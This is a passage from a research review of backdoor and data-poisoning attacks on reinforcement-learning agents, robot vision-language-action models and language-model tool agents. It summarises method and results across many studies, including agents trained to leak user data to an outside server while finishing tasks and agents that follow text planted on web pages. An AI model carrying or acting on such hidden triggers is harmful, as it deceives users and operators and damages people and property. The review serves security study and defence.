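The backdoor worked almost as well over 15 further steps as on a single step, and the scores did not fall steadily as the duration increased. The model's 20-step window limits how long the effect can last, because the backdoor switches off once the trigger drops out of the window. In a car that makes ten decisions a second, that is two seconds at most, which is long enough to cause a crash but far too short to drive to another destination. A model with a longer window might allow a longer effect, but the experiment did not test one.

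The test was also easy in two ways. Its only target action was an extreme one, the kind that had been easiest to plant in the team's other tests. And the agent only had to repeat that action, so the results do not show that one trigger can produce a sequence of different actions. The scores do not measure what happened to the robot during those 15 steps.

### Can an attacker steer the agent somewhere?

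Dai and colleagues describe three ways to use an action-level backdoor against a self-driving car:

- The attacker makes the car turn sharply at a crowded junction and causes a collision.
- The attacker changes the route through several actions that each look harmless. The car misses its motorway exit, takes an unusual side street and stops in a secluded place.
- The attacker uses the same backdoor to send the car to a different destination by changing when the trigger appears, without retraining anything.

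These are illustrations, and the team tested none of them on a car.

The sharp turn is the most plausible, because it needs only one action at a bad moment. Experiments in games and simulated control tasks show that backdoors can reliably produce a chosen action, and BadRL shows that good timing increases the damage.

Reaching the secluded street requires much more, because staying on the motorway, turning and stopping are different actions. The attacker would need several triggers, each linked to its own action. In the UNIDOOR comparison, the average success rate was 85.0% with one backdoor and 67.7% with several. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, three triggered actions in a row would all work 61% of the time at the higher rate and 31% at the lower one. Success rates vary widely between tasks, however. At the 98.2% that UNIDOOR achieved in CartPole with several backdoors,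 ten actions in a row would all work 83% of the time.

The car would also keep trying to reach its original destination, the school, between triggers. If it missed an exit, it would normally look for another route, and the attacker would have to intervene again. An agent that recovers well from errors is therefore harder to divert as well as harder to damage. The attacker also has to limit the damage, because a crashed car can't reach the secluded street.

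The repeated-trigger experiments measured a collapse in performance, which doesn't show that an attacker can steer the agent to a chosen outcome. Suppose a car earns 10 for arriving at the school and nothing otherwise. It earns nothing whether it hits a tree at the first corner or drives safely to the attacker's destination, so you can't tell from a return of zero which one happened. Dai and colleagues conclude from returns near zero that their attack can "successfully hijack the entire policy trajectory". Their attack stopped the agent from doing its task, but they did not report that the agent went anywhere the attacker had chosen.

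The attack success rate cannot fill this gap, because it measures control over single actions and ignores where the agent goes between triggers.

There is even less evidence that one backdoor can steer an agent to many destinations. Ma and colleagues' CartPole backdoors could drive the cart left or right, which shows some choice over the action. But the pole fell after 10 or 11 steps either way, so changing the direction did not give the attacker a different useful outcome.

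A convincing demonstration would have to report how often the agent reached the attacker's destination, how often a clean agent got there under the same conditions, how many triggers were needed, and whether the agent could still function on the way. Supporting the claim about reuse would also require the same unmodified agent to reach further destinations chosen only after training. Yang and colleagues measured arrivals at an attacker's destination, but they had trained their agent to go to that particular place.

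Such an attack might also look different from the failures in the existing tests. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defence, lists a sharp drop in return and persistent target actions as common signs of an active backdoor in a single agent. A lander that fires its engine until it crashes shows both signs, but a car that drives normally between a few wrong turns might show neither until it fails to reach its destination.

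## Are agents trained on recorded data exposed in the same way?

Agents trained on recorded data are easier for an attacker to reach than online learners, but harder to control. Developers often train on datasets that someone else collected and published. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset. A developer downloads the dataset, trains an agent on it, tests the agent in normal conditions and deploys it. The attacker does not interfere with the training run and needs no access to the environment until presenting the trigger.

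An attacker who only supplies recorded data has to finish poisoning it before training starts. The SleeperNets attacker calculates rewards from the agent's current values, and UNIDOOR adjusts its rewards as training progresses. An attacker who only supplies data cannot do either. They also usually don't know which algorithm the developer will use, and they cannot check whether the agent has learned the backdoor.

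The learner has a weakness of its own, because it cannot test what the data tell it. In the red-light example, a reward of 1 for driving on did not mislead an online learner, because a collision followed. In a recording, the only thing that follows is the next recorded step. Suppose the attacker takes a record of the car braking, adds the trigger, and changes the action to "drive on" and the reward to 1. The next state in the record is still the car waiting safely at the light, which has a value of 9. The learner therefore calculates

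$$Q(\delta(s),\text{drive on}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$$

This is more than the 7.1 for braking. Q-Incept creates the same false credit in an online learner's records, but an offline learner cannot drive through the light and discover the mistake.

### Bad actions recorded as good ones

BAFFLE, first released in 2022 and published at a security conference in 2024, pairs a trigger with a poor action and a high reward. Poor actions are hard to find because most datasets come from fairly competent policies, so Gong and colleagues trained a second agent on the same data to earn as little reward as possible and used its actions. Giving good actions low rewards instead would teach the agent to avoid them, but not necessarily to choose bad ones.

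One study poisoned 10% of the data for three simulated robots and a lane-keeping task in the driving simulator CARLA, then trained agents with nine offline algorithms (the paper's conclusion mentions only four). When the trigger was absent, these agents performed 3.4% worse on average than agents trained on clean data, although one algorithm lost about 35% on Hopper, one of the robots.

The table shows the percentage by which performance fell when the trigger stayed on for 20 steps. A fall of 100% would mean that an agent did as badly as the worst one the researchers had trained.

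| Algorithm | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Walker2d | Lane keeping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLAS-P | 82.8 | 40.0 | 74.1 | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| Behaviour cloning | 86.4 | 41.3 | 76.2 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| BCQ | 57.8 | 52.1 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 56.5 |
| IQL | 80.2 | 59.4 | 63.5 | 9.1 | 53.0 |
| CQL | 48.2 | 58.9 | 54.9 | 36.1 | 49.5 |
| SAC-off | 0.4 | 33.8 | 47.7 | 94.0 | 44.0 |
| All nine algorithms | 63.2 | 53.9 | 64.7 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

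Clean agents barely reacted to the same triggers, so the losses come mainly from the backdoor. Twenty triggered steps in a row did far more damage than 20 spread over an episode. On Walker2d, the average loss was 64.7% when the steps were consecutive and 14.9% when they were spread out.

No algorithm was immune, but the average losses don't reliably show which one is safest. SAC-off has the lowest average loss because it had hardly learned some of the tasks. On Hopper, its return without the trigger was 496, compared with 3,559 for the best clean agent, so it had little room to fall. Its 94% loss in lane keeping, where its return only fell from −16 to −135, is misleading for the same reason.

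Weak agents also distort the driving average. Five of the nine poisoned agents earned less than 50 points without the trigger, while the best clean agent earned 440. The other four lost 34% on average, which is a better estimate of the attack's effect on an agent that can drive. Behaviour cloning had only the fifth-largest average loss of the nine, although Gong and colleagues single it out as more vulnerable.

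Two later teams reran BAFFLE as a baseline for their own attacks, and it did less damage than in the original experiments. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same algorithms on Hopper and Walker2d with a different trigger that lasted up to ten steps. Returns fell by 16.0% on average, compared with about 44% for the same six combinations of algorithm and task in the original, and did not fall at all for IQL on Hopper. In *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a 20-step trigger reduced BCQ's return on Walker2d by 2%, compared with 59% in the original. These results may understate BAFFLE's effect, because researchers have little reason to tune a baseline carefully, but they still suggest that the original figures depend heavily on the set-up.

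### How cautious algorithms respond

Even with unpoisoned data, offline learners have to estimate the value of actions that the recordings rarely or never show. They may overestimate it and, because they can't try the actions during training, never correct the error. Many offline algorithms are therefore designed to limit this overestimation. CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) considers only actions similar to the recorded ones, and IQL (implicit Q-learning) avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions.

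This caution might also protect somewhat against poisoning. If the attacker's action looks unlike anything else in the data, CQL may lower its value enough to cancel the false reward. But a poisoned record is part of the dataset, so the learner may treat its action as familiar. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) notes that these algorithms were not designed for deliberately poisoned data.

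CS-GBA is designed to get past the caution by making the poison resemble ordinary data. It also targets the records that should influence the learner most, rather than random ones. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data for three simulated robots and compared the results with those of BAFFLE at 10%. The table, calculated from the returns in the paper, gives the percentage of return each agent lost when the trigger appeared at regular intervals.

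| Task | Algorithm | BAFFLE, every 10 steps | CS-GBA, every 10 steps | CS-GBA, every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | CQL | 61 | 87 | 8 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 58 | 90 | 39 |
| Walker2d | BCQ | 47 | 82 | 47 |
| Half Cheetah | CQL | 37 | 39 | 22 |
| Half Cheetah | IQL | 27 | 49 | 39 |
| Half Cheetah | BCQ | 22 | 29 | 17 |
| Hopper | CQL | 97 | 98 | 29 |
| Hopper | IQL | 96 | 97 | 11 |
| Hopper | BCQ | 5 | 48 | 26 |

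With a trigger every ten steps, CS-GBA did more damage than BAFFLE in every row, though sometimes only slightly. On Hopper with CQL, the two losses are almost equal, but BAFFLE had already cut the agent's normal return to 951, compared with 1,941 for CS-GBA. A developer would probably have rejected the BAFFLE agent before deployment.

The effect weakens quickly as triggers become less frequent. On Walker2d, CQL lost 87% of its return with a trigger every 10 steps but only 8% with one every 20. With one every 50, no agent lost more than 26%. Zhao and colleagues' claim that their attack penetrates the defences of cautious algorithms therefore holds mainly for frequent triggers. They did not report how clean agents react to the same triggers, so some of the loss may come from the altered observations themselves.

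Their explanation is only partly convincing. If CQL rejected unfamiliar actions, the attack should have failed when the team replaced its actions with ones generated by BAFFLE's method. Yet this version still cut the return by 70% on Walker2d, and it did more damage than the full attack on Half Cheetah. The choice of records made a larger difference. When the team poisoned a random 5% of the Walker2d data, CQL lost 15% of its return instead of 87%.

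Poisoning more of the data did not improve the backdoor. Doubling the rate from 5% to 10% reduced CQL's normal return from 3,430 to 2,382 on Walker2d and from 1,941 to 937 on Hopper, although the return hardly changed on Half Cheetah. An online attacker could notice such a decline and poison less, but a data supplier has to guess the right amount in advance.

No cautious algorithm was consistently the safest. BCQ lost the least performance under CS-GBA on all three robots when the trigger appeared every ten steps, but it lost more than CQL and IQL on Walker2d when the trigger appeared every 20. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) found another ranking in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they used no trigger and tried to lower performance in general. On Walker2d, IQL lost at most 33% of its return while CQL and BCQ lost up to 82%, though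 IQL started with only about half of CQL's return.

### Agents that copy actions

False rewards have no effect on behaviour cloning, but Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, showed that changing the observations can be enough to plant a backdoor. They added a small visual mark to some of the images in which a simulated racing car was accelerating, and left the demonstrator's actions unchanged. The policy learned to associate the mark with accelerating. Someone who checked the recorded actions would find nothing wrong, because each one suited the situation.

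With 2.31% of the dataset poisoned, the mark made the policy accelerate in 96% of cases, compared with 31% for a policy without the backdoor. Without the mark, the backdoored policy's average score was 839, almost the same as the clean policy's 841. Timing again made a large difference. When the mark appeared on 100 randomly chosen steps, the score fell only from 833 to 795. When the researchers chose moments at which the policy very strongly favored another action, the average score was −4,732, with a standard error of 1,179, so the damage varied widely between runs. A fainter mark lowered the score only to 577.

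Sequence-model policies are also imitators, but they use rewards in an unusual way. The best-known example, the Decision Transformer, takes the return still to be earned as one of its inputs:

$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots$$

During training, it learns to make its predicted action $\hat a_t$ match the recorded action $a_t$. For continuous actions, it minimises the average of

$$\lVert \hat a_t - a_t\rVert^2$$

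The reward only changes the return recorded next to an action; this formula does not favor actions with higher rewards. When the model is used, its owner specifies a high return, and the model predicts the action that would appear in a recording with that return. Suppose a recording shows the trigger followed by driving through a red light. A Q-learner would learn to favor that action if its reward were +1 and avoid it if its reward were −20, whereas a Decision Transformer learns to reproduce it in both cases.

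Dai and colleagues tested this by changing the rewards paired with the target action while planting a backdoor. In three sequence models on Hopper and Walker2d, the rewards made almost no difference to attack success or benign performance. The test used an extreme target action, the easiest kind to plant, so it is less informative about harder targets. But the result is what we would expect from the training formula. The reward schemes that determine whether an attack on an online learner succeeds have little effect on these models.

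The choice of target action mattered much more. Averaged over six tasks and the same three models, TrojanTO succeeded 97.9% of the time when the target was at the edge of the permitted range, but 55.0% of the time when each component of the action had a different, mostly intermediate value. BAFFLE succeeded only 11.2% of the time on the second target.

### What TrojanTO's averages conceal

TrojanTO had an average success rate of 0.719 and benign performance of 0.914 across all tasks, models and target actions, compared with 0.369 and 0.792 for BAFFLE. The results for TrojanTO by task are averages over three target actions, with success rate first and benign performance second, both in per cent.

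| Task | Decision Transformer | Graph Decision Transformer | Decision ConvFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 36.2 / 88.2 | 50.8 / 76.6 | 93.1 / 85.4 |
| Half Cheetah | 100 / 98.2 | 96.7 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Walker2d | 99.0 / 92.6 | 41.8 / 100 | 99.5 / 98.2 |
| AntMaze (finding a way through a maze) | 29.6 / 84.3 | 33.4 / 96.3 | 57.2 / 88.4 |
| Kitchen (handling kitchen objects) | 96.9 / 45.5 | 88.9 / 88.7 | 96.0 / 98.2 |
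| Pen (turning a pen with a robot hand) | 66.1 / 100 | 66.7 / 97.6 | 42.8 / 98.4 |

TrojanTO did worst in the maze. In the kitchen task, its backdoor worked well in the Decision Transformer but cut the model's normal performance by more than half. Some middling averages combine complete success with near-total failure. On Hopper, for example, the Decision Transformer took the extreme target action every time but took the other two target actions only 2% and 7% of the time.

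The pen task shows why precise control is difficult, since each action has 24 components and all of them have to be close to the target. TrojanTO never succeeded with the mostly intermediate target in any of the three models.

The exact figures for BAFFLE are doubtful. For the Decision Transformer on three tasks, the paper gives the same pairs of numbers twice, once with success and benign performance swapped. The version in which success rises with more poison is more plausible. With it, BAFFLE would average about 0.33 for success and 0.83 for benign performance, which would widen TrojanTO's lead in success and narrow its lead in benign performance. Three other pairs are identical to those of another baseline, which suggests a copying error.

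The two attackers also have very different access. BAFFLE poisons 10% of a dataset before someone else trains on it. TrojanTO modifies a finished model, using ten trajectories that the attacker can collect by running that model. Dai and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 0.3% because their test datasets average 3,318 trajectories, and ten is 0.3% of that. But TrojanTO doesn't poison those datasets, and its attacker doesn't need to have them, so the 0.3% isn't directly comparable to BAFFLE's 10%.

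Another of their experiments is more relevant to an attacker who can only supply data. They poisoned whole trajectories and trained Decision Transformers on the result, again with the extreme target action. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the success rate was 62% on Hopper, 9% on Half Cheetah and 0% on Walker2d. At 50%, it was 96%, 23% and 3%, respectively. Success on Walker2d reached 100% only at a poisoning rate of 90%, when benign performance had fallen to 6%.

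On this evidence, sequence models that control robots are hard to backdoor through data alone, but vulnerable to someone who can change the finished model. Imitation alone does not protect a policy, since the racing policy was easy to backdoor. That policy chose among five actions, whereas the robot models had to produce several precise numbers at once.

### A deletion request that activates a backdoor

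A data supplier may be able to influence the agent again after training. Privacy rules can allow contributors to withdraw their data, and the provider may then have to remove that data's influence from the model, a process called machine unlearning. The UBA-ORL attack exploits this process.

The attacker contributes two batches of data with the same trigger. The first pairs the trigger with bad actions and the second pairs it with good actions, and both have high rewards. The second batch largely offsets the first, so the trigger has little effect on the trained agent. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the second batch, which leaves only the harmful association.

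Wang, Li and colleagues tested TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL on Hopper and Walker2d. A trigger lasting up to ten steps lowered the return by an average of 10.1% before the provider deleted the second batch and 33.5% after it retrained without that batch. Deleting the same number of clean trajectories had a much smaller effect, which is good evidence that the second batch had been suppressing the backdoor. In three further tests with a faster, approximate form of unlearning, the trigger lowered returns by 25 to 33%.

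The backdoor was not always well hidden before the deletion. For IQL on Hopper, the trigger already lowered the return by 26.0%. For BCQ on Walker2d, the gap between the returns with and without the trigger grew after the deletion mostly because the agent got better at its normal task. Its return without the trigger rose from 1,716 to 2,654, while its return with the trigger hardly changed, from 1,822 to 1,777.

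Wang, Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack needs a provider who will delete one batch and keep another from the same contributor. Deleting everything the attacker had supplied would remove the harmful batch too. The experiments gave the attacker advantages that a real contributor might not have. The researchers chose the sizes of the two batches separately for each combination of task and algorithm, and generated the bad actions with the same type of algorithm that the provider used.

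## Are robots and language-model agents built on large pretrained models exposed?

Robots and software agents built on large pretrained models are exposed to backdoors, mainly because they learn their tasks from recorded demonstrations. Researchers have demonstrated such backdoors since 2024 in language-model agents that shop, browse the web or write code, and since 2025 in models that control robot arms. The newest robot attacks go further than most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning, because they make the robot complete a different task instead of just failing at its own.

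### How these models learn their tasks

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot actions. For a robot arm, each action is usually seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation and one for the gripper. Pretraining gives the model a general command of images and language. A developer then fine-tunes it, meaning trains it further, on demonstrations of the tasks that a particular robot has to do. For OpenVLA, an open model that several of these studies use, fine-tuning minimises the average of

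$$-\log f_\theta(a\mid v,\ell)$$

over all demonstrated steps. Here $f_\theta(a\mid v,\ell)$ is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated action $a$ for image $v$ and instruction $\ell$. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5 and 0.11 if it is 0.9. This is a form of behaviour cloning, so there is no reward to show whether the demonstrated action was a good one. If a few demonstrations contain a trigger and show a different task, the model learns to copy those as well.

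A tool-using agent is a language model that repeatedly writes a short plan, takes an action such as searching a website or calling another program, and reads the result. Developers fine-tune these agents on records of completed tasks, often collected in bulk or downloaded from public repositories. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this fine-tuning as a natural place to insert a backdoor.

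Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent. An attacker can supply poisoned training records, or publish a base model that already contains a backdoor. The third way targets developers who train a cheaper agent on records produced by a strong "teacher" agent, which is increasingly common. If the attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses, text planted there can make the teacher take the action the attacker wants, and the developer then trains the cheaper agent on the record of that action.

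This third attacker never touches the training data. In a simulated customer-service task, agents trained on such records obeyed the planted text every time, up from 17% before training. On simulated websites, the rate rose from 41% to 92%. The agents already obeyed the text fairly often before training, so the training made an existing weakness much worse.

### Making a robot fail and making it do something else

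In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared eight existing attacks on the open models OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. Six of the attacks alter what the robot sees or reads after training, and the other two are backdoors. The simulated tests used LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten object-handling tasks each.

The existing attacks mostly made the robot fail or freeze. One backdoor, BadVLA, caused failure in nearly 100% of trials on all three models. But failure is an easy goal, because almost any sufficiently wrong movement causes it. It is also hard to attribute to the attack if the robot often fails anyway. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for better measurements.

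They then built a backdoor, BackdoorVLA, that makes the robot carry out a whole sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations. Part of the trigger appeared in the camera image and part in the instruction. Each cell below gives the percentage of triggered trials in which the robot completed the attacker's sequence, followed by the percentage of ordinary trials in which it completed its own task.

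| Task suite | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 100 / 88.0 | 87.8 / 76.0 | 56.7 / 83.0 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.0 / 92.7 | 53.3 / 78.0 | 82.2 / 90.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 92.2 / 93.2 | 44.4 / 71.0 | 10.0 / 74.0 |
| LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 19.2 / 76.6 | 21.0 / 19.0 | 44.0 / 55.0 |
| Average | 75.4 / 87.6 | 51.6 / 61.0 | 48.2 / 75.5 |

The overall average for the attacker's sequence is 58.4%. A robot's general skill limits how reliably it can complete the attacker's task, which probably explains SpatialVLA's result on LIBERO-10, where it completed only 19% of its own tasks. But skill doesn't explain why OpenVLA completed 77% of its own tasks in that suite and only 19% of the attacker's. Li and colleagues suggest that the poisoned demonstrations cover too little of LIBERO-10, because its tasks are varied and each has few demonstrations. The π0-fast figures are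 uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives 43.3% for LIBERO-Object and 3.3% for LIBERO-Goal under what appear to be the same conditions.

The attacker's sequences came from the same benchmark as the ordinary tasks, so the models had probably learned most of these movements anyway. The backdoor mainly had to switch the models from one known skill to another.

Li and colleagues tested two backdoors on a real Franka arm running π0-fast. With the first, the robot completed the attacker's task in 50% of triggered trials and its own task in 60% of trials without the trigger. For this test, they trained a separate model for each of the two target tasks. The second backdoor, which forces the gripper open, succeeded 20% of the time.

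### One poisoned demonstration in a hundred

A year later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, reported much higher attack success with only 1% of demonstrations poisoned. They tested OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 on the same four suites, with 500 ordinary and 500 triggered episodes for each combination. The attack was meant to make the robot ignore its instruction when an extra object appeared in the scene, pick up that object and put it on a plate.

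On average across all models and suites, the robots completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered episodes, and in 68.6% on the suite with the longest tasks. They succeeded on ordinary tasks 87.4% of the time, compared with 91.2% for models without a backdoor. That gap is approximate because the 91.2% comes from other publications, whose tests may have differed. The attack was most successful against π0.5 on LIBERO-Object, where the robot completed the attacker's task 86.8% of the time and its ordinary tasks 95.6% of the time.

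Huang and colleagues also measured failure and redirection separately, and their results show that the two rates can differ widely. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of triggered episodes in which the robot failed at its own task, and the second is the percentage in which it completed the attacker's. All figures are averages over the four suites. GoBA is another earlier attack that tries to redirect the robot.

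| Model | No backdoor | GoBA | BackdoorVLA | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 32.3 / 0 | 94.2 / 7.7 | 93.7 / 10.6 | 98.8 / 75.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.8 / 0 | 79.5 / 17.2 | 70.3 / 16.8 | 94.7 / 79.0 |
| π0 | 8.7 / 0 | 73.3 / 13.3 | 74.8 / 17.9 | 91.1 / 78.3 |
| π0.5 | 5.9 / 0 | 73.9 / 13.9 | 72.3 / 16.6 | 89.1 / 80.3 |

On OpenVLA, GoBA made the robot fail its tasks almost as often as the new attack did, but it got the robot to finish the attacker's task only about a tenth as often. Completing the attacker's task is much better evidence of control than failure is, because OpenVLA without a backdoor failed about a third of its tasks but never completed the attacker's task.

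The team also recorded how far the robots got. With all three attacks, the robot nearly always moved towards the attacker's object. On OpenVLA-OFT in the LIBERO-Spatial suite, GoBA failed mostly between lifting the object and releasing it, where its completion rate fell by 50 percentage points. BackdoorVLA's rate fell by 45 points between releasing the object and leaving it stable on the plate. The new attack completed all five stages, from approach to stable placement, in 86.4% of episodes.

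Huang and colleagues think that earlier attacks fail at this poisoning rate because the ordinary demonstrations outweigh the few poisoned ones. In conventional training, the updates from the two kinds of data conflicted 68% of the time. Their method reduced this to 38%.

The comparison is less dramatic than it looks. Li and colleagues reported 61% for BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA with 2% of the data poisoned, far above the 10.6% it scored here with 1%. Some of the difference may come from the new target task and from a rival team adapting the attack. More importantly, the new attack requires control over how the model trains as well as over some of the data, so it doesn't show that someone who only contributes 1% of the demonstrations could achieve the same result.

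The physical test ran π0.5 on a small robot arm across four tasks, with two poisoned training demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. In 80 trials with the trigger, the robot completed the attacker's task 46 times and failed at its assigned task 72 times. In 80 trials without the trigger, it completed its assigned task 48 times, compared with 50 for a clean model. With so few trials, the attack's 57.5% success rate could be off by about ten points in either direction. Huang and colleagues describe the result as feasible redirection rather than reliable control, which seems right.

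### Household agents that plan in words

Some robot systems use a vision-language model only to choose high-level actions such as "pick up the cup", and other software controls the exact movements. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors in such agents in two household simulators. When the agent first saw a particular object, it was meant to abandon the user's task for good, so this is a policy-level backdoor like the one in the 2019 grid world. The attacker's tasks involved moving the object somewhere it didn't belong, and successful runs took nine steps on average. The researchers judged success by the final state of the simulated home. The attack succeeded in 59 to 81% of triggered scenarios on two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. On GPT-4o, which the researchers could train only with a simpler method through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the rates were 32 and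 56%.

The open models completed only 18 to 34% of the users' tasks, although this was slightly more than the same models completed after training on clean data. They were far better at the attacker's task because it was a single well-practiced routine, whereas the users wanted many different things.

Confining the attack to scenarios with the trigger was harder. When Zhan and colleagues trained InternVL3 on a mix of poisoned and clean demonstrations, it started the attacker's plan in 81% of trigger-free scenarios in one simulator. A second round of training reduced this to zero.

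### Tool-using agents: a changed outcome or only a changed step?

Language-model agents give an attacker an option that few game-playing agents offer: the agent can do something harmful along the way and still deliver what the user asked for. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, set out the possibilities. If $q$ is the user's request, $ta_i$ the agent's thought and action at step $i$, and $o_i$ the result that comes back, the probability of a whole run is

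$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(ta_i\mid q,\,ta_{<i},\,o_{<i})$$

where $<i$ means everything before step $i$. An attacker can change the final answer $ta_N$, with a trigger either in the request or in a result that the agent reads later. Or the attacker can change only some of the earlier steps and leave the answer correct.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, to favour one brand in a simulated web shop when a trigger appeared in either the request or the search results. With 50 poisoned records, the agent chose the brand every time when the trigger was in the request and 78% of the time when it was in the search results. Clean agents chose the brand in up to 9% of the search-result cases. The backdoored agents still completed about 90% of purchases, but what they bought matched the request less well. With the trigger in the request, their average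 score was 48, compared with 62 to 65 for clean agents.

The team changed only a step by teaching an agent to prefer one translation service. The agent used that service more often and completed about as many tasks as before. This is a rather weak example of a backdoor, since every translation request activates it and any of the services would do the job. But Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary triggers make agents more dangerous, because innocent users set them off without knowing. Such triggers fall outside the NIST definition, which requires a trigger to be rare.

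Boisvert and colleagues provide a clearer case, in which agents took an extra action that sent user data to an outside server and then carried on with the task. With 100 poisoned records added to 4,000 clean ones, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model leaked data in 97% of test tasks and completed tasks about as often as a cleanly trained agent. The leak rate rose sharply between 80 and 100 poisoned records. With 80, the model leaked data in only 1% of tasks, and 40 had no effect.

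When the same team instead trained a web agent to leave for another site, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. At the same 5% poisoning rate, web agents that leaked data still completed 14 to 16% of their tasks. An operator who watches only task success could notice the redirection but would probably miss the leak.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, backdoored a shopping agent so that it bought the most expensive item after three different manipulated actions in a row, each of which depended on a further signal. On four language models, each step succeeded 95 to 100% of the time, and incomplete sets of signals almost never activated the backdoor. If failures at different steps are independent, Llama 3.1 would complete all three steps about 92% of the time, a little below the 97% average in the paper. The result for a model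 that also processes images is less certain, because its third step has a success rate of 100% in one table and 75% in another.

Qiu and colleagues also claim that the backdoor makes agents better at their normal work. This holds for one of the two models that already had training in online shopping. Its success rate was 68% with the backdoor and 56% after clean training, while the other model performed about the same either way. The two general-purpose models did better after clean training.

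Most of these models are small or no longer current. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but mostly by planting triggers in an agent's plans, memory or tools without poisoning its training. In a coding task, one attack through memory succeeded in 78% of triggered cases with GPT-5 mini and 87% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under attack, GPT-5 mini still passed 75% of its tasks, compared with 82% without an attack, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 85%, compared with 76%. These results show that newer agents can also misbehave while doing their job, but they provide little evidence about how easily someone could train a backdoor into the models themselves.

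### Backdoors that come with the base model

Developers usually train a downloaded model further, but this may not remove a backdoor. *BadAgent* (2024), an early attack on language-model agents, found that fine-tuning on clean data did little to remove backdoors. In 2025, Boisvert and colleagues also found that attack success rates stayed above 90% after training on thousands of clean examples.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, got a different result with agents that fix software. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and to 7% on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two studies differ in tasks, models and training, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the results. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues also show that an attacker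 can prepare a model so that more of the backdoor survives.

They tested for a single harmful command, not a whole manipulated task. The backdoor would also be hard to hide in the larger model, which solved 33.7% of the benchmark problems before they inserted it and 6.7% afterwards.

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning did almost nothing to remove the backdoor in either study. In the software study, the attack's success rate stayed at 20% on the smaller model and moved from 7 to 8% on the larger one. In Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service task, reinforcement learning raised task success from 35 to 45% and left the leak at 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, which the leak didn't prevent, so leaking had almost no effect on the reward. The trigger was also absent during this training, so even a backdoor that disrupted the task would not have lowered the reward.

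### What carries over from reinforcement learning

As in classic reinforcement learning, a small share of poisoned data can plant a backdoor and leave normal performance largely intact. The theory of rewards mostly doesn't apply, because a model that copies demonstrations needs only enough consistent examples, whereas SleeperNets and Q-Incept had to make the target action worth more than its alternatives. None of the studies of robots and tool-using agents described here tampered with the rewards in a later reinforcement-learning stage, so it is unclear whether attacks that do so would work on large pretrained agents.

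An attacker can exploit memory more easily in a language-model agent than in the 2019 grid-world agent, which needed a recurrent network to remember a trigger that had disappeared. A language-model agent normally keeps a record of its earlier actions in its input, so once it has started on the attacker's plan, it can use that record to continue.

Pretrained robot models also seem easier to backdoor through data than the smaller sequence-model policies that copy recorded movements. Those policies rarely learned a backdoor on a two-legged robot even when half the trajectories carried it, whereas BackdoorVLA often worked with 4% poisoned. This may be because BackdoorVLA's poisoned demonstrations showed complete, natural movements instead of a single odd action, but no study has compared the two directly.

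The robot results include a count of how often the agent reached the attacker's goal, which the repeated-trigger experiments with UNIDOOR and TrojanTO lacked. But in every case the attacker had chosen that goal before training. Li and colleagues needed a second model for a second target, and nobody has shown a robot or tool-using agent that accepts new goals through an existing backdoor. Huang and colleagues didn't test unfamiliar surroundings, but Zhan, Ha and colleagues ran a small test of 27 tasks in places such as gardens and garages, and their backdoor still activated 92% of the time.

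Larger models have not proved safer so far. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the records for their customer-service task, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

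## How much access does an attacker need?

An attacker needs access twice, once to plant the backdoor and once to show the agent the trigger. The most successful robot attack so far needed control over how the model trained, which few outsiders have. Two attacks published in 2026 need much less access. In one, the attacker supplies only a simulator, and in the other, only an opponent for the agent to practise against. Getting a trigger to work on a real robot is a separate problem, and attacks that do well in simulation have often failed at it.

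Published attacks assume one of six positions, listed here roughly from most to least access.

| Position | What the attacker can change | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
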